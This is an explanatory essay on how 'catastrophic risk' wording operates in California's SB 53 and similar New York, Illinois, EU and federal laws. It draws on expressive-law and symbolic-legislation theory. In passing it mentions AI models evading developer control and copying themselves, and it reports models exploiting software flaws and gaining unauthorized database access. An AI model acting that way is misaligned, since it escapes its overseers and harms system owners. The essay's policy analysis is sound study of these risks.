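# What Catastrophic-Risk Language in AI Law Does Beyond Its Enforceable Duties

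## What AI laws say about catastrophic risk and what the words trigger

American state laws on the most powerful AI models define "catastrophic risk" with numerical thresholds. California's definition covers the risk that a model will help cause death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, commonly known as SB 53, on September 29, 2025. Goodwin's law firm alert *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the country's first safety law for "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models, and gives January 1, 2026 as its effective date. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same definition in laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union regulates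 a broader "systemic risk", and a US federal statute of 2022 defines "global catastrophic risk".

The duties attached to these words are modest compared with the harms the words describe. Under the three state laws, companies mostly have to publish documents about how they handle the risk and tell a state office when something goes wrong. None of the three sets a level of risk above which a company may not release a model. So people who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether such a law helps, and much of that disagreement is about the wording.

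Three terms from the study of law and politics recur in the argument. The expressive function of a law is the effect it has through its message rather than through the threat of sanctions. A no-smoking rule works this way when people put out their cigarettes even though no inspector is in sight. Symbolic legislation has a stated aim far stronger than its means of achieving it, so it mainly signals concern. An example would be a statute that declared a river's pollution intolerable but gave nobody the power to stop it. Agenda-setting is the process by which an issue becomes one that government must deal with. A statute can contribute by giving officials a name for the problem, an office to handle it and a deadline for a report.

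People disagree about what the phrase "catastrophic risk" achieves in these laws beyond the duties a court could enforce. Some argue that naming the risk makes it a legitimate concern of government, opens reporting channels and gives later rules something to build on. Others argue that weak language satisfies the demand for action, so legislators never write the stronger law.

### The definition, piece by piece

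SB 53 applies to "frontier developers" and places its heavier duties only on "large frontier developers." A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The definition of catastrophic risk in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) starts with a "foreseeable and material risk", but the statute doesn't explain either adjective. Lawyers know foreseeability from negligence cases and materiality from securities law, but neither term sets a probability threshold. A developer that estimates the chance of a mass-casualty event at one in a thousand has to judge for itself whether that risk is material.

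The risk can come from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so risk from a model that never leaves the company's own servers can also count. The model does not have to be the only cause of the harm, as long as the company's activity would "materially contribute" to it.

The threshold is either more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The common shorthand of "50 deaths" is too narrow, because 51 serious injuries would also meet the threshold. Property can be intangible, which presumably includes data and money, so a cyberattack that destroyed more than $1 billion worth of records could qualify. A fall in the value of shares does not count, so a stock market slump after the attack would not add to the total.

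All this harm must arise from a single incident, another term the statute doesn't define. If a model ran 10,000 separate frauds that took $200,000 each, the losses would reach $2 billion, and a court would have to decide whether the frauds were one incident or 10,000. Harm that builds up slowly across many unrelated chatbot conversations appears to fall outside the definition, however large the total.

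The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of a short list of things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

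A criminal who directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network is supervising it, so on a natural reading the oversight condition excludes that attack from the second item, even if more than 50 patients die. The list clearly covers human misuse only when it involves weapons of mass destruction.

Finally, the statute excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the statute's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model). The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government, which would include lawful military use. The third is risk of harm from a frontier model in combination with other software, where the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

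SB 53's whistleblower protections use a second, slightly wider definition of catastrophic risk, which replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model". An employee of a frontier developer can therefore report risks from the company's smaller models, to which the publication duties do not apply.

### From findings to penalties

A statute's findings record the facts and reasons that led the legislature to act, and nobody can violate them. Its operative provisions create a duty, a power or a penalty. "Catastrophic risk" appears in both parts of SB 53, and its legal force varies considerably depending on where it appears.

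The act opens with 16 findings. One records a "concern" that advanced AI could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, and gives hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. This finding has no condition about human oversight, so it is broader than the definition that follows. Another states that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary. The last finding states that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care", but no operative section imposes a duty of care.

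Findings do have legal uses, though. SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally to carry out its purposes, and a judge unsure of those purposes would look at the findings. A separate finding at the end of the act gives the California Legislature's reasons for restricting public access to official records, as California's constitution requires for any law that does so.

The definition of "catastrophic risk" determines how far the law's other provisions reach but imposes no duties itself. It is also harder to change than some of the law's other definitions. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The law does not require the same review for "catastrophic risk". The department's recommendations are not binding, and only the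 legislature can act on them.

Every large frontier developer must write and publish a "frontier AI framework" describing its approach to ten topics listed in the statute. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the company's countermeasures, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. The company decides what its approach to each topic will be.

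The company must also comply with the framework, so a promise that was once voluntary becomes enforceable. But the company can rewrite the promise, as long as it publishes any material change within 30 days along with a justification. The weakness of this arrangement is that the law penalizes only a breach, and a vague framework is harder to breach than a precise one.

Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers' reports cover basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not catastrophic risk. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if they describe what kind of material they removed and why.

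Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, unless they specify another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, which include actual harm from a catastrophic risk, within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

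The definition also limits what developers may say. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. This is one of the few parts of SB 53 that depend on whether a company's statements match the facts, and it covers blog posts and interviews as well as formal reports.

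SB 53 protects employees who reasonably believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, although older California law still protects other workers who report violations. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue without waiting for the state to act and can recover attorney's fees. Nothing else in SB 53 gives a private person the right to sue.

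The civil penalty is small. A large frontier developer faces up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. Every developer in this group has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid forbidden false statements, but the penalty section does not apply to them.

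Causing a catastrophe is not one of these violations. If a model helped kill a thousand people, a company that had published its documents, followed its framework and reported on time would owe nothing under SB 53. It might well owe damages under other laws, which the act does not change.

The phrase also has full legal effect in one provision that removes rules. SB 53 overrides any local law from 2025 or later that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a California city could not adopt a stricter rule on the subject.

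### What California left out

SB 53 sets no safety standard, requires no audit and gives no official the power to approve or block a release. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis from shortly before passage, *SB 53* (2025), calls the approach "very light-touch" and explains that developers need only describe whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks.

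Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stricter, and SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, was stricter still. According to the committee's list of late changes to SB 53, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. They also replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential filings. They merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk and added several of the exclusions it now contains.

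SB 53 provides for no auditor or inspector, so someone else has to notice violations. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's text largely supports this. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send, but SB 53 gives it no power to look for incidents they don't report.

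### The same risk in other laws

Newsom's signing statement presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York followed it closely when it amended its own frontier AI law in March 2026. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines catastrophic risk as California does, with the same exclusions. Summaries from before the amendment give a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, which no longer applies.

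New York has stronger reporting and oversight provisions around the definition. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a dedicated office within the Department of Financial Services receives the reports. That office can make rules and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. No large frontier developer may operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement is weaker than the license it resembles, because the items the act lists for the statement are names, addresses, owners and contacts, with nothing about risk, and the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

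Illinois also adopted the definition, in a law that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to mandate independent third-party audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from 2028 an outside party must check every year whether a large developer has substantially complied with its publication duties and its own framework. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a company with a weak framework, provided the company followed it. The audit still adds to California's scheme, because someone other than the developer sees the unredacted documents.

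The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk without specifying a number of deaths or dollars. The definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Recital 110* gives examples that include weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and models that copy themselves, as well as discrimination, disinformation and damage to democratic processes. A recital is the EU's counterpart to a finding, so it guides interpretation but is not binding.

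To decide which models fall under the rules, regulators use a threshold for training compute. The act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure (Sayssa, *Systemic risk*, 2025). Companies with such models must notify the Commission, evaluate the models, and assess and mitigate the risks. They should evaluate a model particularly before it first goes on the market (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 114*). They must also report serious incidents to the Commission and to national authorities (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 115*). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*).

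The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, uses the most sweeping language. It defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Its examples of global threats include nuclear war, asteroid impacts, and accidents with emerging technologies. Its duties fall on the government. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency must coordinate an assessment and report to Congress every ten years.

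| Law | Wording | Threshold | Main duties | Receiving body | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California Legislature | "Catastrophic risk": foreseeable and material risk of mass harm from listed kinds of model conduct | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property loss, in one incident | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
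| Amended RAISE Act, New York State Senate | Same as California | Same as California | As in California, with 72-hour incident reports and a disclosure filing | Office within the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Illinois General Assembly | Same as California | Same as California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
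| AI Act, European Union | "Systemic risk": large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models | No figure for harm; presumption of high-impact capabilities above 10^25 training operations | Evaluate models; assess and mitigate risks; report serious incidents | European Commission and national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, U.S. Code | "Global catastrophic risk": events that could significantly harm or set back civilization worldwide | No figure | Federal assessment and a report every ten years | Four committees of Congress | None |

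In these laws, stronger language about catastrophe does not come with stronger duties. The federal act refers to human extinction but imposes no duties on companies. The EU definition covers many harms, of which catastrophe is only one, yet it triggers the heaviest obligations. A company with $10 billion in turnover could be fined up to $300 million in the EU, compared with $3 million for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois.

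The three state laws are a closer comparison because they share a definition. Illinois has the strictest duties of the three and the plainest text, with no findings about AI. It added an audit requirement without changing the wording of California's definition, while New York copied the definition and required no audit. The definition therefore does not by itself determine whether a law goes beyond disclosure.

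## The case that naming the risk does useful work

If companies obeyed laws only to avoid fines, SB 53 would probably change little, because its fines are so small. Supporters need another account of how such a law works, and legal scholars have been developing one since the 1990s. In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, McAdams (2000) complains that economists who study law overwhelmingly assume that only its sanctions matter. Expressive theories concern the effects a law would still have if nobody ever collected a fine.

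These theories come from work on smokers, drivers, duelists and voters, and applying them to AI companies under SB 53 goes beyond that work.

### Changing norms and meanings

The simplest version of the case concerns social norms, the shared standards by which people approve or disapprove of one another. A dog owner who cleans up in an empty park is usually following a norm, because no officer is there to write a ticket. *On the Expressive Function of Law* (Sunstein, 1996) argues that legal "statements" make most sense as a way to change norms.

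The norm among AI developers might be that a responsible company publishes a risk assessment with every powerful model. Once engineers, customers and journalists expect one, a company that skips it will be expected to explain why, even if the attorney general never sues. But Sunstein adds the condition that legislators should not enact a legal statement that has bad consequences, however noble it seems. The seriousness of SB 53's message is therefore not enough to justify the law under his test.

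*Social Meaning and Social Norms* (Lessig, 1996) objects that talk of norms leaves out context. When Preston Brooks caned Senator Charles Sumner on the Senate floor in 1856, he did more than break a norm against hitting people. Because masters caned slaves, the caning marked Sumner as an inferior, whereas a challenge to a duel would have treated him as an equal.

Lessig's main example is the effort to stamp out dueling. One method was to make it a crime. Duelists then risked jail as well as being shot, but a gentleman who refused a challenge still looked like a coward. Another method, which looks milder in the abstract, was to bar duelists from public office. Gentlemen also had a duty to serve their community, so a man who refused could now plausibly say that he was protecting his ability to serve. Lessig uses the term "ambiguation" for this technique, in which the law gives an act a second,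 more respectable meaning.

SB 53 could have a similar effect on a safety researcher who asks to delay a launch. The law makes the company publish a framework and follow it, so colleagues who might otherwise see the request as timid or disloyal may see it as a way to keep the company out of legal trouble. That makes it easier to ask for a delay, largely regardless of the size of the fine.

Lessig also describes "tying", which makes a meaning clearer. People can see a fine as a punishment or as the price of doing something, so Lessig, following the legal scholar Dan Kahan, suggests attaching fines to a penalty that plainly condemns, such as a short jail term or public shaming. To a company with $10 billion in revenue, a $1 million fine might look like a modest fee for keeping quiet. It looks less like one when a court also finds that the company misled the public about a catastrophic risk.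 This is a fairly good argument for the dramatic wording, because a finding of a "disclosure violation" sounds clerical.

Lessig admits that social meanings are local, contested and sometimes hard to know. Staff at an AI company might come to see the framework as a sign that the company takes risk seriously, or as legal paperwork.

### Changing what people expect of each other

Lessig also points out that compliance can collapse suddenly. Paying taxes is just conforming when nearly everyone does it, but once enough people cheat, an honest taxpayer starts to feel like a "chump" for paying.

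Cooter (2000), in *Do Good Laws Make Good Citizens?*, uses a model from his earlier work to explain how behavior can jump like this. Suppose citizens are deciding whether to do something public-spirited that takes time or money or exposes them to risk. A few would accept a large burden, many would accept a small one, and about a fifth would accept none. The burden on each person also falls as more people join. Participation grows as long as the next most willing person would accept the current burden, and shrinks when the burden is more than those already taking part would accept.

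In Cooter's example, participation below 20 percent falls to zero, while participation above 20 percent settles at 50 percent. Either outcome can sustain itself, so the result depends on what people expect at the start. If people believe the government, it could move participation from zero to 50 percent by announcing that citizens will do their part. Economists call such an announcement cheap talk because it changes nobody's material incentives, so any effect would come from changing expectations.

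Cooter calls this use of law hazardous because officials would need to know a lot about costs and attitudes. In the example, an announcement that raised expected participation from 5 to 15 percent would fail because participation would fall back to zero, while one that raised it to 25 percent would succeed. A legislature is unlikely to know in advance where the tipping point for AI developers lies.

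McAdams's theory reaches a similar result with less information. It starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, a solution that people choose because it stands out. Two shoppers who lose each other in a department store want to meet but have not agreed on a place. If a sign suggests the information booth, each will probably go there because they expect the other to do the same, even if neither respects the management or thinks the booth is a particularly good place to meet.

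A law can act like the sign. If a government announced "drive on the left" where no custom existed, most drivers would keep left to avoid a crash, even if everyone knew the government would never punish anyone. McAdams argues that law often does this better than private advice because it gets more publicity, it stands out from other messages, and officials may earn a reputation for predicting what people will do. But a private body can also create a focal point. AI companies had already made voluntary safety commitments before SB 53, so the law's expressive contribution is only what it added to those.

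McAdams describes further ways for law to change behavior where people have settled habits. A new rule may compete with an old habit by making people wonder whether others will keep following the habit. A law may also label something that people can then build a custom around. Suppose two roads cross and no rule gives either priority. Each driver wants to keep going while the other slows down, and with the payoffs McAdams uses, one encounter in nine ends in a collision. If someone then puts green poles along one of the roads, the poles carry no message, but drivers can start to yield whenever they see them, and over time the collisions stop.

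"Catastrophic risk" could be a label of this kind. For example, companies might begin to warn rivals about faults that fall within the definition while keeping ordinary bugs to themselves, though SB 53 does not require such warnings. Law can also clarify a boundary that people already use but cannot always identify. SB 53 does this only partly, because its numerical thresholds are clear but its undefined terms leave companies room to disagree about which risks count.

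### Two developers, with and without a reason to cheat

An example with invented numbers shows when expectations are enough. Two AI developers must each decide whether to publish their risk assessments, without knowing the other's choice. If both publish, the public trusts the industry more and each gains 4. A developer that publishes alone gets 0, because its rival quotes the warnings to customers. A developer that withholds gets 3 whatever the other does.

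| One developer's payoff | Rival publishes | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | 4 | 0 |
| Withhold | 3 | 3 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival will publish, publishing is worth 4*p* on average and withholding is worth 3, so publishing is better only when *p* is above 75 percent. Two companies that each put the probability at 60 percent will both withhold and get 3, although each would get 4 if both published.

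A statute could solve this problem without a fine. If it convinced each company that the other was 90 percent likely to publish, publishing would be worth 3.6 on average, and both would do it. In one experiment that McAdams cites, a mere suggestion from the experimenters raised successful coordination from 40 to 98 percent. But a company needs more reassurance when it has more to lose. If publishing alone left it with -5 instead of 0, it would publish only if it thought its rival was at least about 89 percent likely to do so. McAdams likewise notes that when failing to coordinate means a plane crash, a proclamation may not persuade pilots to give up their own expensive precautions.

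Now suppose a company that withholds while its rival publishes gets 5, perhaps because it wins over the rival's nervous customers.

| One developer's payoff | Rival publishes | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | 4 | 0 |
| Withhold | 5 | 3 |

Withholding is now better whatever the rival does, so no belief about the rival is enough to make a company publish. Both companies withhold and get 3, although both would still be better off if both published. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the companies can escape it only if the payoffs change. For both to keep publishing, the expected penalty for withholding must be more than 1, so that a company that withholds while its rival publishes gets less than 4. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If that chance is one in four, the fine has to exceed 4.

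Even then, a company's choice can depend on what it expects its rival to do. With an expected penalty of 2, a company will publish if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to publish. Publishing becomes the better choice regardless of what the rival does only when the expected penalty is above 3. So a moderate fine and a public expectation can together lead companies to publish when neither would be enough alone.

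Much of the argument about SB 53 depends on which of these situations AI developers are in. If each unit in the example stood for $10 million, the maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, would be a tenth of a unit. A fine that small would not be a problem in the first situation, but it would be close to useless in the second.

Supporters have usually described something like the first situation. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release of July 9, 2025, announces that SB 53 will codify voluntary commitments by companies including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so create a "level playing field". This agrees with Cooter's advice that governments should first align law with the norms that already help people cooperate. But a company might want a level playing field in either situation, whether it needs reassurance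 that others will publish or knows that rivals profit by holding back.

The companies may also differ in how much they want to avoid conflict. *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report of a lecture by McAdams on his 2015 book *The Expressive Powers of Law*, includes his concession that some people enjoy a shouting match. A focal point helps people avoid conflict, which these people do not mind, so only sanctions or respect for the law will make them comply. One developer with this attitude could disrupt coordination among the rest.

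### Law as information

McAdams adds in his 2015 book that people can learn from a law's passage. A new smoking ban may reveal that more people disapprove of smoking than a smoker had thought. It may also reveal that lawmakers now believe secondhand smoke is harmful. Nonsmokers become more willing to object, and smokers, expecting objections, put out their cigarettes.

An AI law that names catastrophic risk is more plausible as evidence of legislators' attitudes than as evidence of the danger itself. When California enacts such a law, investors, insurers and job applicants learn that the state's elected representatives take the subject seriously. Developers probably learn little about the danger, since they know far more about their models than legislators do. Outsiders might learn something about it, but how much depends on how the legislators reached their view.

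McAdams cites his work with the economist Dhammika Dharmapala, which uses the Condorcet jury theorem to explain why a vote can be informative. If three people each have a 60 percent chance of being right and judge independently, their majority will be right about 65 percent of the time, and larger groups do better still. The result depends on independence, but SB 53's transparency provisions drew on the recommendations of a single expert group, so legislators who relied on that group were mostly repeating one judgment. Their votes are better evidence that the group persuaded them than that it was right.

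Nadler (2017) argues that people's responses to law also depend on the social groups to which they are committed, using the regulation of risk as an example. An engineer who trusts the California Legislature may take the definition as a reason to be careful, while a colleague who thinks the Legislature is hostile to technology may take it as further proof of that hostility.

### Whether the message matters in itself

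McAdams distinguishes these theories, which are all about effects, from the claim that a law can be good or bad because of what it expresses, whatever its consequences. Elizabeth Anderson and Richard Pildes defended a view of this kind in 2000, arguing that governments, like people, should act in ways that express the right attitudes toward others. On their view, a state that officially ranked some citizens as inferior would wrong them even if nobody's daily life changed.

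On this view, a statute that names the risk of mass death could be valuable because it acknowledges that the public's safety matters. But the statute could also be faulted on the same grounds, because a state that recognizes a risk of 50 deaths and caps the penalty for lying about it at $1 million might express low regard for those lives.

Matthew Adler replied in the same year that the meaning of a law has no moral importance of its own. When an insulting law is wrong, Adler thinks, something else makes it wrong, such as the harm it causes. If he is right, the words "catastrophic risk" matter only for their effects. Supporters of SB 53 usually argue by this standard anyway, since they promise results.

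### Getting the government's attention

Before legislators can argue about a rule, someone has to persuade them to spend time on the subject. John Kingdon observed in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that governments live with many bad conditions and treat only some as problems to solve. He described three largely separate streams: the problems people have noticed, the proposals specialists have been working on, and political events such as elections. A proposal has its best chance when the three come together. That opening is often short, so it helps to have a bill ready.

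SB 53's history follows this pattern quite closely. Newsom convened an expert working group in September 2024, after vetoing SB 1047. Its final report, published on June 17, 2025, described growing risks and recommended more transparency. By early July, the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have barred states from regulating AI. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53 was already before the legislature and covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. About three weeks after the report, he announced that he would add transparency duties for the largest developers.

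Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), help explain how a burst of attention can have lasting effects. Policy on most subjects changes little for years, because a small circle of officials and interest groups runs it and agrees on how to see it. Change tends to come quickly, when critics spread a different image of the subject and take it to a different institution. In one of their main cases, Americans came to see nuclear power as a danger rather than as cheap modern energy, while opponents took their case beyond the industry's allies in Washington. Public interest may fade afterward, but the offices and rules created during the burst often remain.

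A law about catastrophic AI risk presents AI in a new way and brings in a new institution to deal with it. California's AI incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, so for this purpose the state has put AI in the same category as earthquakes and wildfires. An official there can ask for staff or training to deal with AI without first showing that it is part of the office's job.

Both theories are about attention, and neither implies that the resulting policy will be wise. Lawmakers can use a brief opening to pass a bad bill, and an office can outlive the problem that led to its creation.

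### What supporters expect from SB 53

Supporters of SB 53 make three claims that draw on these ideas, mostly without mentioning them. One is that an official definition makes the subject legitimate. When Wiener announced the amendments, he cited both outside experts and the companies' own admissions. He quoted the working group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which found that evidence about loss of control, and about the help models could give novices with weapons of mass destruction, had grown even since its March 2025 draft. The report added, "Frontier AI companies' own reporting reveals concerning capability jumps across threat categories."

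A danger is harder to dismiss as science fiction when AI companies report it, and harder still once it is written into law. But companies have reasons to exaggerate danger as well as to conceal it, since a model described as too dangerous to release also sounds impressive to investors. The argument that naming the risk gives it legitimacy is therefore stronger if someone outside the companies can check their reports.

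The fullest case that reporting duties build offices and produce data is in *Trust but Verify* (Scott Singer, Ziosi and 11 others, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so fast that governments may entrench ineffective rules if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose what they did and why. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, so the disclosures can help legislators write better rules as well as inform the public. The California Report had already called this approach "trust, but verify". Suppose several companies publish different methods for deciding when a model is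 too dangerous, and incident reports later show that one method missed obvious warnings. A legislature could then ban that method with some confidence, which it could not have done in 2025.

Verification is the weak point, because without inspectors or audits California is better equipped to collect claims than to test them. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers partly concede this, since they want the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Their support for the approach is also not wholly independent, because one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the working group that recommended it and has since joined Anthropic. Another, Michael Chen, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which is a small sign that the office can attract people who know the subject.

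The last claim is that later rules can build on terms the law has already defined. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 "a critical first step that will inform the policies that follow" and expect California's early implementation choices to shape how it manages AI risk for years. A legislator who wants to add a duty can use the existing definition, as Illinois did when it required audits, instead of reopening the argument about what counts as a catastrophe.

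McAdams offers some indirect support by discussing an experiment of Schelling's in which two people had to divide $16 and would get nothing if their claims added up to more. A mediator with no power to impose anything proposed $11 for one and $5 for the other, and every pair accepted, because each person expected the other to insist on at least the proposed share. A statutory definition may likewise become the position everyone returns to when negotiations over a new bill get difficult.

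The experiment should also make supporters a little uneasy. The $11 share went to the player who had lost the money and the $5 share to the one who had found it, but the result did not depend on that split being right. If 50 people turns out to be a poor threshold, anchoring will help preserve it.

### Whether the law makes speculation official

Supporters hope, and opponents fear, that naming a risk in a statute will give the worry official standing. If it does, it will do so whether or not the worry is justified, because in McAdams's theory a focal point has to be conspicuous but does not have to be correct. A statute's expressive power is therefore a reason to be careful about which risks it names, but it is not evidence that those risks are real.

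In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson argues that societies tend to marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate. The Catholic Church, for example, praised printing as a "divine art" before it began to see the press as a threat. Dickinson compares the fearful stage to a moral panic and thinks laws written during it age badly. He says they can lock in early designs and that they favor large companies that can afford to comply. He gives the example of Bluesky, a small social network that left Mississippi after the state required platforms to verify users' ages. He would rely mostly on general law, such as negligence, contract and fraud, which judges can adapt to new cases.

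In August 2024, a group of California members of Congress wrote to Newsom opposing SB 1047. They thought the bill focused on extreme and hypothetical dangers and neglected harms AI was already causing. They also doubted that the science was mature enough to support it.

Early rules can be bad, as Dickinson argues, but a duty to disclose commits a state to less than a technical standard would, and it may produce evidence that the fear was misplaced. SB 53 also avoids some of the trouble in Mississippi because its heavier duties don't apply to smaller developers. Dickinson's point about brittle rules is harder to answer, since the yearly review of the act's definitions doesn't cover "catastrophic risk".

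General law is also particularly weak against catastrophes, since a negligence suit normally comes after the harm. A company worth $20 billion that causes $200 billion in damage can pay for only a tenth of it, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Courts adapt the law case by case, which works well when cases are frequent and small but poorly when the first case might involve thousands of deaths.

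The complaint about evidence has weakened somewhat since 2024. Ziosi and colleagues note that models have now found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases, so at least part of the danger is no longer hypothetical. But these incidents fall far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and they are better evidence about cyberattacks than about biological weapons.

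The complaint about priorities does not depend on whether the catastrophes are real. Legislators have limited time, and the definition's high threshold excludes most of the harms the members of Congress were worried about. A state could take both catastrophes and these other harms seriously, but it would have to pass other laws to cover the latter.

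## The case that toothless language crowds out enforceable duties

The catastrophic-risk language in SB 53 could take the place of stronger rules, though the law's supporters expect it to lead to them. Public alarm about AI gives legislators a reason to act and companies a reason to worry about what legislators will do. A statute that describes mass death but mostly requires companies to produce documents can calm the public while placing little burden on those companies. When someone later proposes a binding safety standard, fewer people demand it, and opponents can say that the state already has a law. If the weaker law crowds out a stronger one in this way, California could end up less safe than if it had passed nothing.

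Critics of SB 53 have mostly argued that the law is weak, not that its language crowds out enforceable duties. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scores the act against ten principles for governing AI and finds only partial or vague agreement with them. It calls for verified compliance, whereas SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intent". *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026), also from Stanford Law School, describes the inspections and verification that back up nuclear regulation, most of which SB 53 lacks. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, blames tech industry lobbying for weakening the bill. Even Newsom, who signed it, said it "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

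The other half of the argument, that a weak law can block a better one, draws on decades of scholarship about symbolic legislation.

### Reassuring the public

The political scientist Murray Edelman asked why people stay quiet when a regulatory law fails to give them what it promised. In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), an early version of a chapter in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), Edelman objected to the usual answer, apathy, because it is a state of mind, which nobody can observe. Quiescence, the absence of protest, is observable, and it can come from satisfaction. People want resources, such as money or freedom to act, but they also want symbols that suggest someone has dealt with a threat, and a law can supply the symbols without the resources.

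Econlib's *A Must Read* (2010), a post by the economist Arnold Kling, quotes Edelman's book at length. Edelman contrasts small, organized groups, which have precise information and want specific things, with a large public that knows little and responds to reassurance. He argues that most voters value antitrust law and banking controls "as reassurances that threats in the economic environment are under control". The industry benefits from the public's calm, because organized groups can then claim more than they could have without the law. Edelman also thought that the provisions with the least effect on who gets what tend to receive the most publicity. If the same holds for SB 53, voters would hear about engineered viruses and rogue AI while lobbyists concentrated on who writes the framework and how large a fine can be.

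Kling applied the theory to the new federal consumer finance bureau, which Elizabeth Warren was helping to set up, and expected banks to extract more money with her there than before. A reader replied that the banks would hardly bother to fight a purely symbolic agency. The reader's argument held up better, since the bureau later recovered billions of dollars for consumers.

The same test gives a mixed result for SB 53. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among those warning that any state AI law would be too burdensome. They would have had little reason to object to a law that placed no burden on them. But they were objecting to state laws in general, and before SB 53 passed, legislators removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty by 90%.

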